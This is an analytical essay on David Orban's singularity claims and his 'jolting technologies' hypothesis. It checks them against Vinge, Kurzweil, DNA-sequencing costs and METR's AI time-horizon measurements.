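# David Orban on the technological singularity and accelerating change

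## David Orban and the idea of accelerating technological change

David Orban is an entrepreneur, investor and public speaker who argues that technological progress is speeding up and that artificial intelligence (AI) is about to start improving itself. He calls the result the technological singularity, a change after which the old rules for predicting the future may no longer hold. He took the term and the basic argument from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and much of his work extends their ideas and presents them to business audiences.

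Born in Budapest, Orban studied physics in Milan and Padua and has founded several companies over more than twenty years, according to *Who is David?* on his website. He has invested in Bitcoin since 2010, founded a think tank on decentralized technologies, and chaired Humanity+, an organization that promotes technology as a way to improve the human condition. He also advises and teaches at Singularity University, which trains entrepreneurs and executives in fast-improving technologies. Some press coverage, such as a profile in Business Review, describes him as its founder, but in *We Are About to Colonize the Solar System*, the full text of a June 2026 interview with the Italian news agency Adnkronos, Orban says that Peter Diamandis and Kurzweil founded it in 2008 and that he was in the group that designed it at a NASA research center.

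Orban's published work on the singularity is mostly talks, interviews and blog posts, in which he gives his reasoning only briefly. The steps are easier to follow in the work of the two authors he names as his sources.

### A limit to prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own. He saw four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Greater intelligence would then speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence, so each round would take less time than the one before. The statistician I. J. Good had described the same runaway process in the 1960s, calling it an "intelligence explosion".

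Vinge based his claim about prediction on an analogy. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that a machine that ran such experiments even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and that models based on human inventors and motives would stop being useful. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

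John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for ordinary accelerating progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. Without such intelligence, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He also wrote that the prediction could fail if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, because hardware progress would then level off and no runaway progress would follow.

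The weakest step in the argument is probably the feedback. Vinge wrote that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of ever more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales, which puts the burden of proof on doubters. One obvious reason for doubt is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A runaway depends on intelligence growing faster than this difficulty, and the analogy with evolution does not show whether it would.

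### Doubling, S-curves and accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument starts from measured trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that most forecasters project the present pace of change forward in a straight line, when the historical record shows exponential growth, in which a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate and its doubling time stays the same.

One of his examples is the early internet. In the 1980s it went from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years, and a decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million in the same span. Both are two doublings in two years, so the doubling time is one year, and the number of machines after $t$ years is

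$$N(t) = 20{,}000 \times 2^{t}.$$

After two years this gives 80,000. After ten years it gives about 20.5 million, and after twelve about 82 million, close to the figures in the essay. The percentage rate stayed the same, but about 60,000 machines were added in the first two years and about 61 million in the last two. The general public noticed only the later increase.

Why would technology grow like this? Kurzweil's answer is that people use each generation of tools to build the next. He put it in a small model. Let $V$ be computing power per dollar and $W$ the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power. Together these give

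$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kW, \qquad W(t) = W_0 e^{kt},$$

which is exponential growth. The result depends entirely on the second assumption. If new knowledge becomes harder to find, so that it accumulates in proportion to, say, the square root of $W$, the same model gives growth with the square of time, which is far slower in the long run. Kurzweil assumed the proportionality and relied on history to support it, chiefly a chart of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.

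He thought that each technology follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then very rapid, then flattens as the approach exhausts its potential. The law of accelerating returns is his claim that technologies build on one another, so that a new S-curve takes over as the old one flattens and overall progress is exponential or faster. For computing he counted five successive technologies, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

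The law depends on a steady supply of successors to technologies that stall. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of computer improves a thousandfold over twenty years and then stalls. If a successor is ready each time, three kinds in a row give a billionfold improvement in sixty years, and the overall curve looks like a steady doubling every two years even though each kind stalled. But if the third kind arrives twenty years late, or improves only tenfold, overall progress slows too.

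The standard objection is that growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on resources with no near limit, which are the tools built at each stage for use in the next and the inventiveness of people in changing markets. He put the physical limits of computation at least a century away. These are good reasons to expect people to keep looking for the next technology, which they had found at least four times in computing, but weaker reasons to expect them to find it on schedule.

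The 49 machines also held a surprise. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and Kurzweil's line curved upward. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. This is superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises and doubling times shrink. He explained it by money: spending on computing was growing exponentially as well, which multiplied the rate at which knowledge accumulated. If spending grows as $e^{at}$, the model becomes

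$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k e^{at} W, \qquad W(t) = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{k}{a}\left(e^{at}-1\right)\right],$$

an exponential inside an exponential. (The formula he printed contains a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the assumptions do lead to the "double exponential" he named.)

Kurzweil extended his argument from computing to progress as a whole, where it is weaker. He held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a hundred years of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years, and the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of it. Those figures follow if the whole first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times and the third at eight: 20 years of progress, plus 40, plus half of 80. If the rate instead climbs smoothly from the starting level, the first hundred years of progress take about 30 years, and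 the century produces a little under 15,000. This discrepancy matters much less than the more basic problem that progress, unlike calculations per second per dollar, has no agreed unit of measurement.

### What Orban means by the singularity

Orban takes the trigger for the singularity from Vinge and the growth curve from Kurzweil. In the June 2026 interview, Orban said that programmers now build AI applications, but that soon "the applications themselves will be able to build their own future versions." This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves that then do the same. He expected it within months, called it a phase change, and said that "singularity" is the label for it.

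Orban finds it unhelpful to explain the term "singularity" through black holes, as many writers do, because this explains one complicated and little-known thing by another, and listeners who are not physicists may nod without understanding. General relativity predicts a singularity in black holes, and Kurzweil drew on the comparison, with its "event horizon" that hides what lies beyond. Orban uses the word to mean a barrier or veil. The mechanisms at work afterwards differ from those before, so predictions are more uncertain, and it becomes reasonable to ask which rules will survive.

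This is milder than Vinge's version, in which people must discard the old models. It is closer to Kurzweil, who noted that growth rates stay finite and thought people could still make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. The milder version is easier to defend, which matters because Orban himself makes many predictions about what lies beyond the veil. It also separates the claim that AI will improve itself from the claim that the future will become harder to predict, which singularity writers tend to treat as one. AI systems could come to design their own successors while much of economics, politics and daily life stayed about as predictable as before, so evidence for self-improvement is not yet evidence for the veil.

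Orban used economic history to argue that the present is exceptional. He put average economic growth at 2–3% a year in the twentieth century, compared with a little over 2% per decade in the thousand years before. At those rates, the time the economy takes to double fell from roughly 350 years to between 23 and 35. The two growth rates show a single large increase rather than a rate that keeps rising, and Orban himself describes 2–3% as what people got used to over a whole century.

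Orban also uses the term "singularity" more loosely than he defines it. Later in the same interview, he described it as a "period of transition" that would include brain–computer interfaces and decades of extra healthy life. In *Ten Years Later*, a 2026 blog post, he described living through "a rolling transformation" that was unevenly spread and did not arrive as a single rupture. These descriptions do not flatly contradict his definition, since a phase change can be gradual at close range, but a drawn-out period is harder to date than a singularity that begins when AI first builds its own successor.

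### How the presentation has changed

In November 2011 the podcaster Nikola Danaylov interviewed Orban, who was then running dotSUB, a company that captions and translates online video. *David Orban* (Danaylov, 2011) lists among the topics they discussed the singularity and "our chances of surviving it", life extension, and the arguments against technological progress made by Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

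Orban finished his book *Something New: AIs and Us* in 2015. As he summarized it a decade later, the book's central argument was that people should think about AI at the level of a whole civilization, not an individual mind, because past certain thresholds it would change how societies coordinate and produce knowledge. He now says that the book assumed too easily that advanced AIs would value cooperation. A 2016 interview in the Italian magazine *la Lettura*, available in English from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes the singularity as the move from "restricted" AI, such as the vision system of a driverless car, to "strong" AI that can adapt itself to general goals. The interview doesn't explicitly mention machines building better machines, but that element is clear in Orban's *Radio Interview About The Technological Singularity*, a Hungarian broadcast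 from after the release of ChatGPT. There he said that the book defined the singularity by AIs that "can change their own nature", so the difference may partly come from the magazine's paraphrase.

Orban's *YPO London 2017*, the transcript of a talk to business leaders, is the fullest early text of his case for acceleration. He answered the objection that nothing can grow forever in a finite world with a chart of Kurzweil's, in which each technology levels off in an S-curve but the succession of technologies traces an exponential. He added that exponential trends are easy to dismiss until they reach about one percent of their eventual size, partly because the early data are noisy. A trend at one percent needs only seven more doublings to pass 100 percent. He also said that the next generation of computers would exploit quantum effects as transistors approached atomic size. The AI boom that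 followed ran on silicon chips instead. This illustrates a limit of the S-curve argument, which gives a reason to expect a successor technology but does not identify it.

The Motivational Speakers Agency's *David Orban* reports that he has also given seven TEDx talks, most recently "AI, A Bridge to Tomorrow". No transcripts of these talks or of his Singularity University lectures appear to be available.

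In 2019 Orban began to say that "accelerating" was too weak a word, and by September 2025 this idea was central to his Dubai keynote, *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI and Robots*. He told the audience that computing power had doubled every couple of years for five decades under Moore's law, but that with AI "the doubling time is shrinking". He did not know whether that could last another fifty years. He presented this as a break with the age of Moore's law, but Kurzweil had already reported shrinking doubling times for computing in 2001, so the novelty of Orban's hypothesis has to lie in how he defines and measures the effect.

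## The claim that acceleration is itself accelerating

Orban calls the new effect "jolt", the rate of change of acceleration. Orban (2019) explained it with a rocket in *Jolting Technologies*, a podcast episode from October of that year. The engines push with constant force while the rocket burns its propellant and gets lighter, so its acceleration keeps rising. He argued that some technologies now behave the same way. In a blog post with the same title, he added that ordinary accelerating technologies follow a curve like $2^x$, while jolting technologies follow one like $2^{2^x}$.

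| $x$ | $2^x$ | Doublings since the row above | $2^{2^x}$ | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 8 |

If $x$ counts years, $2^x$ doubles once every year. $2^{2^x}$ doubles once in the first year and eight times in the fourth, and it exceeds four billion by the end of the fifth. The second function is superexponential in the usual sense, meaning that its doubling time shrinks.

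The rocket analogy is looser than it looks. If a rocket starts from rest, and we ignore gravity and air resistance, the percentage growth rate of its speed falls until it has burned fuel equal to about 63% of its launch mass, then rises. Its jolt is positive throughout. A quantity can therefore have a positive jolt while its doubling time gets longer, so it matters a great deal whether Orban means that the jolt is positive or that the doubling time is shrinking.

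### The 2019 examples

DNA sequencing is the example with the best data. Orban cited a cost of $3 billion for a full human genome in 2000 and about $1,000 when he was writing. That is between 21 and 22 halvings, but two prices can't show whether the halving time changed. A steady halving every ten or eleven months would produce the same drop. The starting price is also too high. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that sequencing the first genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The roughly $3 billion was for the whole US project, which also paid for mapping, technology development and work on other organisms.

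The prices in between fell at a changing rate, but not a steadily rising one. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, give the institute's cost per genome from 2001 to 2022. From September 2001 to October 2007 the cost fell from $95 million to $7.1 million, halving about every 20 months. Over the next four years it fell below $8,000, halving about every five months. From then until May 2022 it fell to $525, halving about every 33 months, which is slower than before the plunge. NHGRI dates the start of the plunge to January 2008, when its sequencing centers switched to a new generation of machines. Orban blamed the recent slowdown on suppliers' pricing as patents neared expiration. That may explain part of it, since the centers' costs include reagents and instruments, but the slow phase lasted a decade. The pattern looks more like one technology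 replacing another than like a persistent jolt.

In a February 2020 post on AI, Orban wrote that the computing infrastructure available for AI had grown more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, when Moore's law would have given about sevenfold growth. This also doesn't show that the growth rate was rising. The increase amounts to about 18 doublings in six years, or one every four months, which is very fast but could have been constant.

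Quantum computing fits the formula best. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019) reported a rule of thumb from Hartmut Neven, the director of Google's quantum AI lab, that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate. Quantum chips were improving exponentially, and an ordinary computer needs exponentially more computing power to imitate each improvement. If the number of quantum bits, or qubits, doubles every year, the computing power needed to imitate them after $x$ years grows as $2^{2^x}$. Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, told the magazine he found it hard to call the trend doubly exponential once he counted improvements in both quantum and ordinary computers.

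The quantum example also shows how much the apparent growth rate depends on the choice of measure. In *Quanta of Solace*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Neven's conjecture as a claim about how hard it is to simulate the best quantum computer on a fixed classical machine. The number of qubits in the same quantum hardware grows only exponentially. Neither figure measures how much useful work the quantum computer can do.

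Orban's last example was "AIs designing AIs", for which he referred readers to generative adversarial networks. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes two neural networks that compete during training. The generator produces artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator judges whether a sample is real or artificial. Training adjusts both at once and ideally ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. Each network helps improve the other, but people designed both, and training does not produce better designs. Programs that search automatically for better network designs already existed in 2019 and would have been a closer fit.

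### The 2025 definition

In July 2025 Orban turned the idea into a formal hypothesis. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, a paper that reuses the 2019 title, proposed the Jolting Technologies Hypothesis, which holds that some technologies, AI above all, progress with increasing acceleration. Let $C(t)$ be a measure of capability at time $t$. Then $C'$ is the speed of improvement, $C''$ the acceleration and $C'''$ the jolt. Orban defines superexponential growth as growth with $C''' > 0$, and he states explicitly that he does not mean "faster than exponential". To compare technologies measured on different scales, he uses two normalized versions of the jolt:

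$$J = \frac{C'''}{C}, \qquad J_N = \frac{C'''\,C}{C'\,C''}.$$

The value of $J$ depends on the unit of time, while $J_N$ is a pure number.

He also includes a term for limited resources, such as energy or computing power. If $R$ is the current consumption of the scarcest resource and $R_{\max}$ the highest sustainable level, then

$$J_{\text{effective}} = J \left(\frac{R_{\max} - R}{R_{\max}}\right).$$

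The jolt is half as large when consumption is at half the maximum, and zero when it reaches the maximum. But a jolt of zero only keeps the acceleration constant, so a technology that had reached the limit of its key resource would keep accelerating. Progress can level off only if the jolt turns negative for a while, which the formula rules out as long as consumption stays within the limit.

The bigger problem is that an ordinary growing exponential meets the definition. The third derivative of $e^{kt}$ is $k^3e^{kt}$, which is positive when $k$ is positive, so Moore's law, the trend Orban wants to contrast with AI, also qualifies. His 2019 post predicted that "jouncing" technologies, in which the jolt itself increases, would follow the singularity, but the jolt of a growing exponential already increases. The table applies his formulas to some standard curves. These calculations, and those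 in the rest of this discussion of the definition, are not in his paper.

| Curve | Third derivative | $J_N$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^2$ | zero | 0 | lengthens |
| $t^3$ | positive | 1/3 | lengthens |
| $t\,e^{kt}$ | positive | below 1, rising toward 1 | lengthens toward a fixed value |
| $e^{kt}$ | positive | 1 | constant |
| $2^{2^t}$ | positive | above 1, falling toward 1 | shrinks |
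| $1/(T-t)$ | positive | 3 | shrinks to zero at time $T$ |

Even a technology that is leveling off can have a positive third derivative. On a logistic S-curve, the third derivative is positive below about 21% of the ceiling, negative in the middle, and positive again above about 79%, where progress is still slowing but the slowdown is easing. This matters for AI benchmarks because many have a maximum score. Orban sensibly recommends analyzing them only before they saturate.

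Doubling times depend on the percentage growth rate, $\alpha = C'/C$. When $\alpha$ rises, doubling times shrink. Its derivative is

$$\alpha' = \frac{C''C - (C')^2}{C^2},$$

so doubling times shrink exactly when $C''C > (C')^2$. The third derivative does not appear in this condition.

Orban contradicts himself in two consecutive paragraphs. In the first he calls a positive jolt necessary but not sufficient for shrinking doubling times. In the second he writes that rising acceleration implies a rising percentage growth rate, which is false for $t^3$. The claim that a positive jolt is necessary isn't quite right either. A capability that grows as $1 + t^2$ has no jolt, yet it takes one unit of time to go from 1 to 2 and only 0.73 to go from 2 to 4, though later doublings take longer. Shrinking doubling times require rising acceleration over the long run, but not at every moment. Orban also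 gives $t\,e^{kt}$ as a form of superexponential growth, but its percentage growth rate, $k + 1/t$, falls steadily.

Orban can keep most of his claim if "jolting" simply means that doubling times shrink. This definition matches his 2019 formula and excludes a constant-rate Moore's law. Anyone can check it by plotting capability on a logarithmic chart and looking for an upward bend. It is also easier to measure than a third derivative, because each derivative amplifies the noise in the data. If yearly measurements have independent errors of size $\sigma$, their second differences have errors of about $2.4\sigma$ and their third differences about $4.5\sigma$. However, fewer technologies meet this definition. DNA sequencing meets it around 2008 but not afterward, and Orban's figures for AI computing are inconclusive.

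$J_N$ may also be useful. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a common way to model self-improving AI is an equation that links the rate of progress to the current level of capability. The simplest version is $C' = C^p$, where a higher $p$ means stronger feedback. For this equation, $J_N$ equals $2p - 1$. Doubling times shrink when $p$ is above 1, but the jolt is positive whenever $p$ is above ½. At exactly ½, capability grows with the square of time, as in the case where knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square root. So someone who expects substantially diminishing returns to AI research and no runaway growth could still accept the hypothesis as Orban defines it.

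Outside this simple family of curves, $J_N$ is a poor measure of how explosively a quantity grows. For $2^{2^x}$, it falls from about 3.0 at $x = 0$ to about 1.2 at $x = 4$, even though the doubling time halves each time $x$ increases by 1.

### Detecting jolts in simulated data

Orban used Monte Carlo simulations, which generate artificial data with random variation, to test whether a program could recognize a jolt. He did not test the hypothesis on measurements of real technologies. His simulations of AI agents included exponential, logistic and jolting series. The program smoothed each series, estimated its derivatives and applied a "hybrid" detector that combined the size, pattern and duration of peaks. The table gives his results, except for the last column, which is not his.

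| Noise | Jolting series detected | False alarms among other series | Share of alarms that are correct if one series in ten jolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.05 | 68% |
| Medium | 0.92 | 0.08 | 56% |
| High | 0.85 | 0.15 | 39% |

The last column is much less encouraging because only one in ten series jolts in that scenario. Among 1,000 noisy series, the detector would find 85 of the 100 that jolt but also raise 135 false alarms among the other 900. The one-in-ten share is arbitrary, and if half of all series jolted, 85% of the high-noise alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the true share, but screening many benchmarks for a rare pattern will produce mostly false alarms.

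The simulations also don't match the definition. Orban treats an alarm on an exponential series as an error, although every exponential has a positive third derivative. The detector must therefore be responding to something narrower than the property he defines.

Orban acknowledges in the paper's conclusion that "empirical validation with real-world data remains essential", but he is less careful elsewhere. The paper's discussion section presents the results as support for the hypothesis, and Orban's *Research & Code Repository* lists an application of the detector to "AI agent capabilities data", although the agent data in the paper are simulated. Within days of publishing the paper, he wrote on his blog that new measurements by the evaluator METR had confirmed the hypothesis.

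### How much Kurzweil had already claimed

Orban distinguishes his hypothesis from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he describes as an overall exponential trend. But the 2001 essay that he cites already argues for double exponential growth, and Kurzweil did not confine it to computers. He made it part of the law itself and claimed it for miniaturization as well. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers gives calculations per second per $1,000 in year $y$ as

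$$10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}.$$

This is the same kind of curve as Orban's $2^{2^x}$, with a much slower buildup. It implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

Kurzweil also considered faster growth and rejected it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he noted that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, it becomes infinite at a finite date, like $1/(T-t)$ in the table above. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he thought the data matched a double exponential. Orban's definition came later and is vaguer than Kurzweil's claim, because it covers both curves and many slower ones.

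Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had also tested the idea on real data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They examined six historical series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant exponential rate and found that doubling times were shrinking. Their study is better evidence for the restated claim than anything in Orban's paper, which does not cite it. However, they could not determine which superexponential curve fitted best. The candidates included Kurzweil's double exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They also warned that a good fit to the past may not predict the future.

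The two joined exponentials resemble another of Orban's definitions. His project website, Jolting Technologies, describes phases of exponential growth interrupted by sudden jolts. This definition fits DNA sequencing much better than a sustained positive third derivative does, and it is close to Kurzweil's picture of one technology taking over from another. It also implies a different forecast, because a jolt that ends gives no reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

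Growth in some technologies has slowed instead. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, cite figures for DRAM, the main working memory of computers. For twenty years the capacity of a new chip quadrupled every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Kurzweil found that doubling times for computing power shrank, but those for DRAM lengthened, so rising growth rates are not a general law even within computing.

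Orban builds on Kurzweil mainly by changing what to measure. Kurzweil used charts and fitted curves to track how much computing a dollar buys, while Orban wants to use a statistical test to measure what AI systems can do. This is reasonable, because more computing power does not automatically produce more capable AI, but it also means that historical hardware trends cannot confirm his hypothesis. He needs a measure of AI capability that covers several years and does not run into a ceiling.

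## When Orban expects the singularity, and the evidence from AI progress

Orban seldom gives dates. His most specific ones come from the June 2026 interview, in which he said that AI would reach recursive self-improvement "literally in these very months". The summary line of Adnkronos' Italian version, *Stiamo per colonizzare il sistema solare* (2026), has the same phrase ("in questi mesi"), so the wording was not introduced in translation. Orban also expected the first adventurous users to have brain–computer interfaces within five years, by mid-2031, if regulators allow it. He thought that within ten years many people would be asking how they could do without one.

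Orban had been more cautious in April 2025. His blog post *AI 2027* discussed the scenario of that name, in which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors forecast that AI companies would automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Orban reported that their estimates for the arrival of a "superhuman coder" peaked around 2027, and that public forecasts put AGI about five years away. He gave no date of his own, though he thought the jolting pattern made the superhuman-coder forecast plausible. The evaluator METR had published a chart showing exponential progress in AI ability, and Orban made the testable prediction that the progress would be "actually super-exponential".

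### An economy that doubles every year

In the 2026 interview, Orban mentioned other people's projections, without naming a source, in which AI raises economic growth to "over 100% per year", so that the economy doubles annually. He said it matters little whether the figure is 100% or 50%, because either would bring as much change in five years as occurred between the year 1200 and the twentieth century.

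At the growth rates Orban gives, 2% a decade for seven centuries and then 2–3% a year for one century, an economy becomes 29 to 77 times larger. Doubling every year for five years makes it 32 times larger, which is within that range, but growing 50% a year for five years makes it less than eight times larger. Either rate would be far outside experience. China's economy, which Orban cites as an example of growth that people marvel at, grew by about 14% in 2007, its best year this century.

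### How METR measures AI ability

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its "time horizon" is the closest thing to the measure of capability that Orban's hypothesis needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's estimated chance of success is

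$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two-hour job. METR times people who have little context, like new hires, and a program can score most of the tasks. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

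METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth might have sped up since 2024. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ each year, which is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months.

### The July 2025 "confirmation"

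Orban announced that METR had confirmed his hypothesis, but the two doubling times he compared came from different sets of tasks. He said METR's doubling time had dropped from seven months to four, and called this "EXACTLY what 'jolting' means". The seven months came from METR's own software tasks. The four months was the median across nine other benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Doubling times on those benchmarks ranged from 2.5 months, a 28-fold increase per year, to 17 months, a 1.6-fold increase.

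The nine-benchmark figures were also rougher, because METR did not run most of those tests itself and had to estimate how long people would take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that many of the data are less robust than those in the original study.

Orban had better evidence available. In the same post, METR noted that growth on the original tasks may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024, and that newer models such as OpenAI's o3 were above the old trend. Orban was probably right that progress had sped up, but he supported this claim with the wrong comparison.

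### One change of pace or many?

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubling the number that take people eight hours or more. The yearly factors below follow from METR's doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly factor, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
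| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

Some of the extra speed comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This steepened the curve even though the models were the same. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimated times for the others.

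Doubling times get shorter down the table, as Orban's hypothesis predicts. However, the periods overlap, so a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the horizon doubled once a year until the end of 2023 and every three months after that. By the end of 2025, the average doubling time would be 6.5 months measured from 2019, 4 months from 2023 and 3 months from 2024. METR's figures for the new tasks are 6.4, 4.3 and 2.9 months. The match is only rough, because METR fits a line through many models instead of averaging over a period.

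The difference is important for dating the singularity. If the doubling time stays at three months, the horizon grows 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from three months, the total time for all future doublings is

$$3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + \dots = \frac{3}{1 - 0.9} = 30 \text{ months},$$

and the horizon becomes infinite in two and a half years. Yet the two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year the second gives about 29-fold growth, less than twice the first, and METR's uncertainty about a single model can be larger than that. After two years the second gives about 40,000-fold growth.

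Comparing periods that do not overlap is a fairer test. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, doubling every 5.6 months. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. The shorter doubling time favors Orban, but it rests on three models, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

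The later gain may be even more impressive than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.7 was in the easier range, and the growth after Sonnet 3.7 was not. The finding also makes time horizons a poor measure for Orban's purpose, because an uneven scale can itself bend the curve.

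Errors in the human times seem to matter less. In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But the comparison used models released up to March 2025, before much of the recent speed-up, and a hyperbola is only one kind of superexponential curve.

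The measure also began to run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Orban's April 2025 prediction has held up in the weak sense that growth became faster than the old trend, but it is not settled whether doubling times are still shrinking.

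### The older claims about computing power

The 300,000-fold growth in AI computing power between 2012 and 2018, which Orban cited in his 2020 argument, doesn't show that the growth rate was rising, because steady growth could have produced the same increase. To show that doubling times were shrinking, he would have needed a figure from the middle of the period. At a steady growth rate, computing power in 2015 would have been about 550 times its 2012 level, so a figure well below that would have supported him.

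In his 2025 post on *AI 2027*, Orban repeated the argument using the chipmaker Nvidia as an example. He wrote that Nvidia's computing power had grown a millionfold in ten years, when "merely exponential" growth would have given less than a thousandfold. But a millionfold increase in ten years is also exponential if the power doubles steadily every six months.

In November 2020 Orban relayed a projection by Raja Koduri, Intel's chief architect, that the power of AI systems would increase 1,000-fold by 2025. Individual processors improved far less. The projection is hard to score without a definition of "AI systems", which could also mean whole data centers, and companies can enlarge those by buying more chips. Growing 1,000-fold in five years means doubling every six months. Orban's figures therefore give a doubling time of four months in the 2010s and six months later, the opposite of a jolt,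 but they measure different things and so do not establish a slowdown.

Orban's early post on jolting technologies ended with two forecasts, which he invited readers to revisit "in a few years". One was that 5G mobile networks and swarms of low-orbit satellites would have a "jolting effect" on the availability of communications worldwide. Satellite broadband has since spread to many remote places, so he was right about the direction. However, he gave no figure for what would count as a jolt, and the share of people with coverage cannot keep accelerating as it approaches 100%.

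In his other, bolder forecast, Orban wrote that self-driving electric cars would transform transportation and that most car companies would not survive, "with the exception of Tesla and one or two others". Toyota, Volkswagen, Ford and most of their large competitors were still making cars in 2026. He set no deadline, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but it has done badly so far.

### AI that speeds up AI research

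The best evidence for Orban's June 2026 claim appeared five months after he made it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

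Other reasonable analysis choices give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

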